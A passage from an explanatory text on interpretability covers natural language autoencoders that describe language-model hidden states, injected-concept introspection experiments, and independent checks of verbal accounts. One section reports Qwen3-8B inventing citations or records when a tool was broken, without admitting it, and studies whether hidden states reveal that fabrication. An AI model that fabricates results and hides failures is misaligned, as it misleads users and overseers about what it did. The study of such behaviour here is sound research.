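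Lek and colleagues note that they measured whether the source text supports the descriptions, not whether the descriptions are accurate about the computation. The percentages therefore probably overstate how often the descriptions are wrong about the hidden state, which also contains predictions and inferences. For example, descriptions of Opus's hidden states suggested that it had inferred that the writer of an English prompt was a Russian speaker. The prompt did not say so, but Opus replied in Russian, and Anthropic later found faulty training data that could explain this.

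Better reconstruction did not make the descriptions more truthful in either study. Anthropic found that the rate of false statements stayed roughly flat during training, while Lek and colleagues found that unsupported statements increased as reconstruction improved. The two groups used different models and judges, so both results may be right.

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, where the first represents Korean royal history and the second represents formal historical prose. After the model processes a passage about Korean royal records, its hidden state is $(0.8,\,0.6)$.

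| Description | True? | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A formal historical text" | Yes | (0, 1) | 0.80 |
| "Quotes the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*" | No | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.13 |

The false description gets the better score because the title implies the right subject. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) calls such wording "grounded but false", meaning that the reconstruction depends on it even though it is untrue. Šekrst and Geld argue more generally in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) that a description can contain enough information to identify a hidden state and still explain it wrongly.

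The objective can also fail to reward true information. Lek and colleagues show that the lowest possible average error for a description is $2-2\lVert\mu\rVert$, where $\mu$ is the mean of the hidden states that fit it. Suppose the hidden state is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "left or right", when correct, rules out half the options, but the mean is still zero, so the best error stays at 2. Their alternative training method, Flow-NLA, accounts for the whole range of hidden states that fit a description. It kept much of the gain in usefulness while limiting the increase in unsupported statements.

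Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried a more direct remedy by having a judge model reward true statements and penalise false ones for the last 50 training steps. This made the descriptions substantially more accurate, but using the reward for longer made them vague. The judge can also only check statements against the text, which a researcher could do by reading it. Statements about the model's beliefs or plans remain unverified.

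### Descriptions of a fabrication

Bazzani and Mossing also applied the method to fabrications. They gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks, such as looking up a citation or checking a status, that it could not complete because a tool was broken. They kept the cases in which the model made something up without admitting it. Descriptions of the hidden states during the invented passage sometimes included phrases such as "mock license records", which suggests that the hidden states contain some trace of the fabrication as the model writes it. Such phrases could serve as a detector only if they were much rarer when the tool works. The results also varied so much between training runs that the researchers did not use this test to compare autoencoders.

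The researchers also tested whether a description of a hidden state could help explain a model's error. They gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. When it answered the last question incorrectly, a judge read a description of the hidden state at the mark and decided whether the mark had influenced the answer. To check the judge's decision, the researchers reran the question without the mark, which showed directly what the model would have answered. Scores on this test stopped improving early in training, and better autoencoders did not help. They suggest this may be because hidden states contain little information about what a model would have done with a different prompt.

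### Reporting an inserted concept

Researchers have no known right answer about the model's internal state against which to check a self-explanation or a description, but they can create one by inserting a concept themselves. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded a model's hidden state after "Tell me about" followed by a word, and subtracted the average hidden state for other words. He then added the resulting vector to the model's hidden state while the model answered whether it detected an injected thought. To pass, the model had to report a thought before mentioning the word, and then identify it.

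Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time at the best layer and strength. The standard Claude models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent. The same injections did not make Opus answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so they did not just make it more agreeable. But some versions trained to avoid refusals often reported thoughts that nobody had inserted. One version of Claude Opus 4 most often named "apple" and "elephant".

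Results from other models vary widely. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), by Macar, Yang and colleagues, tested 500 concepts on Gemma 3 27B. The model detected an injection in 38 per cent of trials on average, but the rate was zero for 63 concepts and at least 90 per cent for 55. When it detected one, it often named the wrong concept. The study reports no false alarms. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B was 75 per cent accurate at telling whether there had been an injection. Adding a document that favoured the idea of introspection lowered its accuracy to 38 per cent, as the false-alarm rate rose to 97 per cent. A suggestive prompt can therefore be enough to produce a false report.

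Even a correct report may include invented detail. When Opus described an injected thought as "overly intense", Lindsey could verify the detection and the concept but not the intensity. In an experiment closer to explaining an answer, he put the out-of-place word "bread" into Opus's reply and asked whether Opus had meant to say it. Opus called it an accident. When he also inserted the concept of bread into the hidden states before that word, Opus accepted the word as intended. Its account depended on its earlier hidden states, as a faithful explanation should, but was still wrong about where the word came from.

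### From an account to a test

A verbal account is most useful for suggesting what to test, especially when researchers don't yet know what to look for. Nobody would have thought to train a probe for "the user is secretly Russian" before reading the descriptions. Each statement in an account needs its own check, and the check must not rely on another model finding the text convincing. For Haiku's answer about Karpathy, the checks might look like this:

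| Statement in the account | Independent check |
|---|---|
| The model answered because the name is familiar | Change only the name in a new session, then suppress the known-answer features |
| The model recalled the paper from a list of his work | Ask for the paper's authors in a new session |
| The model was thinking of well-known deep-learning papers | Suppress or replace that content before the title and see whether the title changes |

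A new session is enough to test the part of the first statement about the prompt. If Haiku names the paper's real authors in the second check, it knew enough to reject its own answer, and the supposed memory is probably invented. The third statement is about the computation, so testing it requires intervening on Haiku itself, with a random change of the same size as a control.
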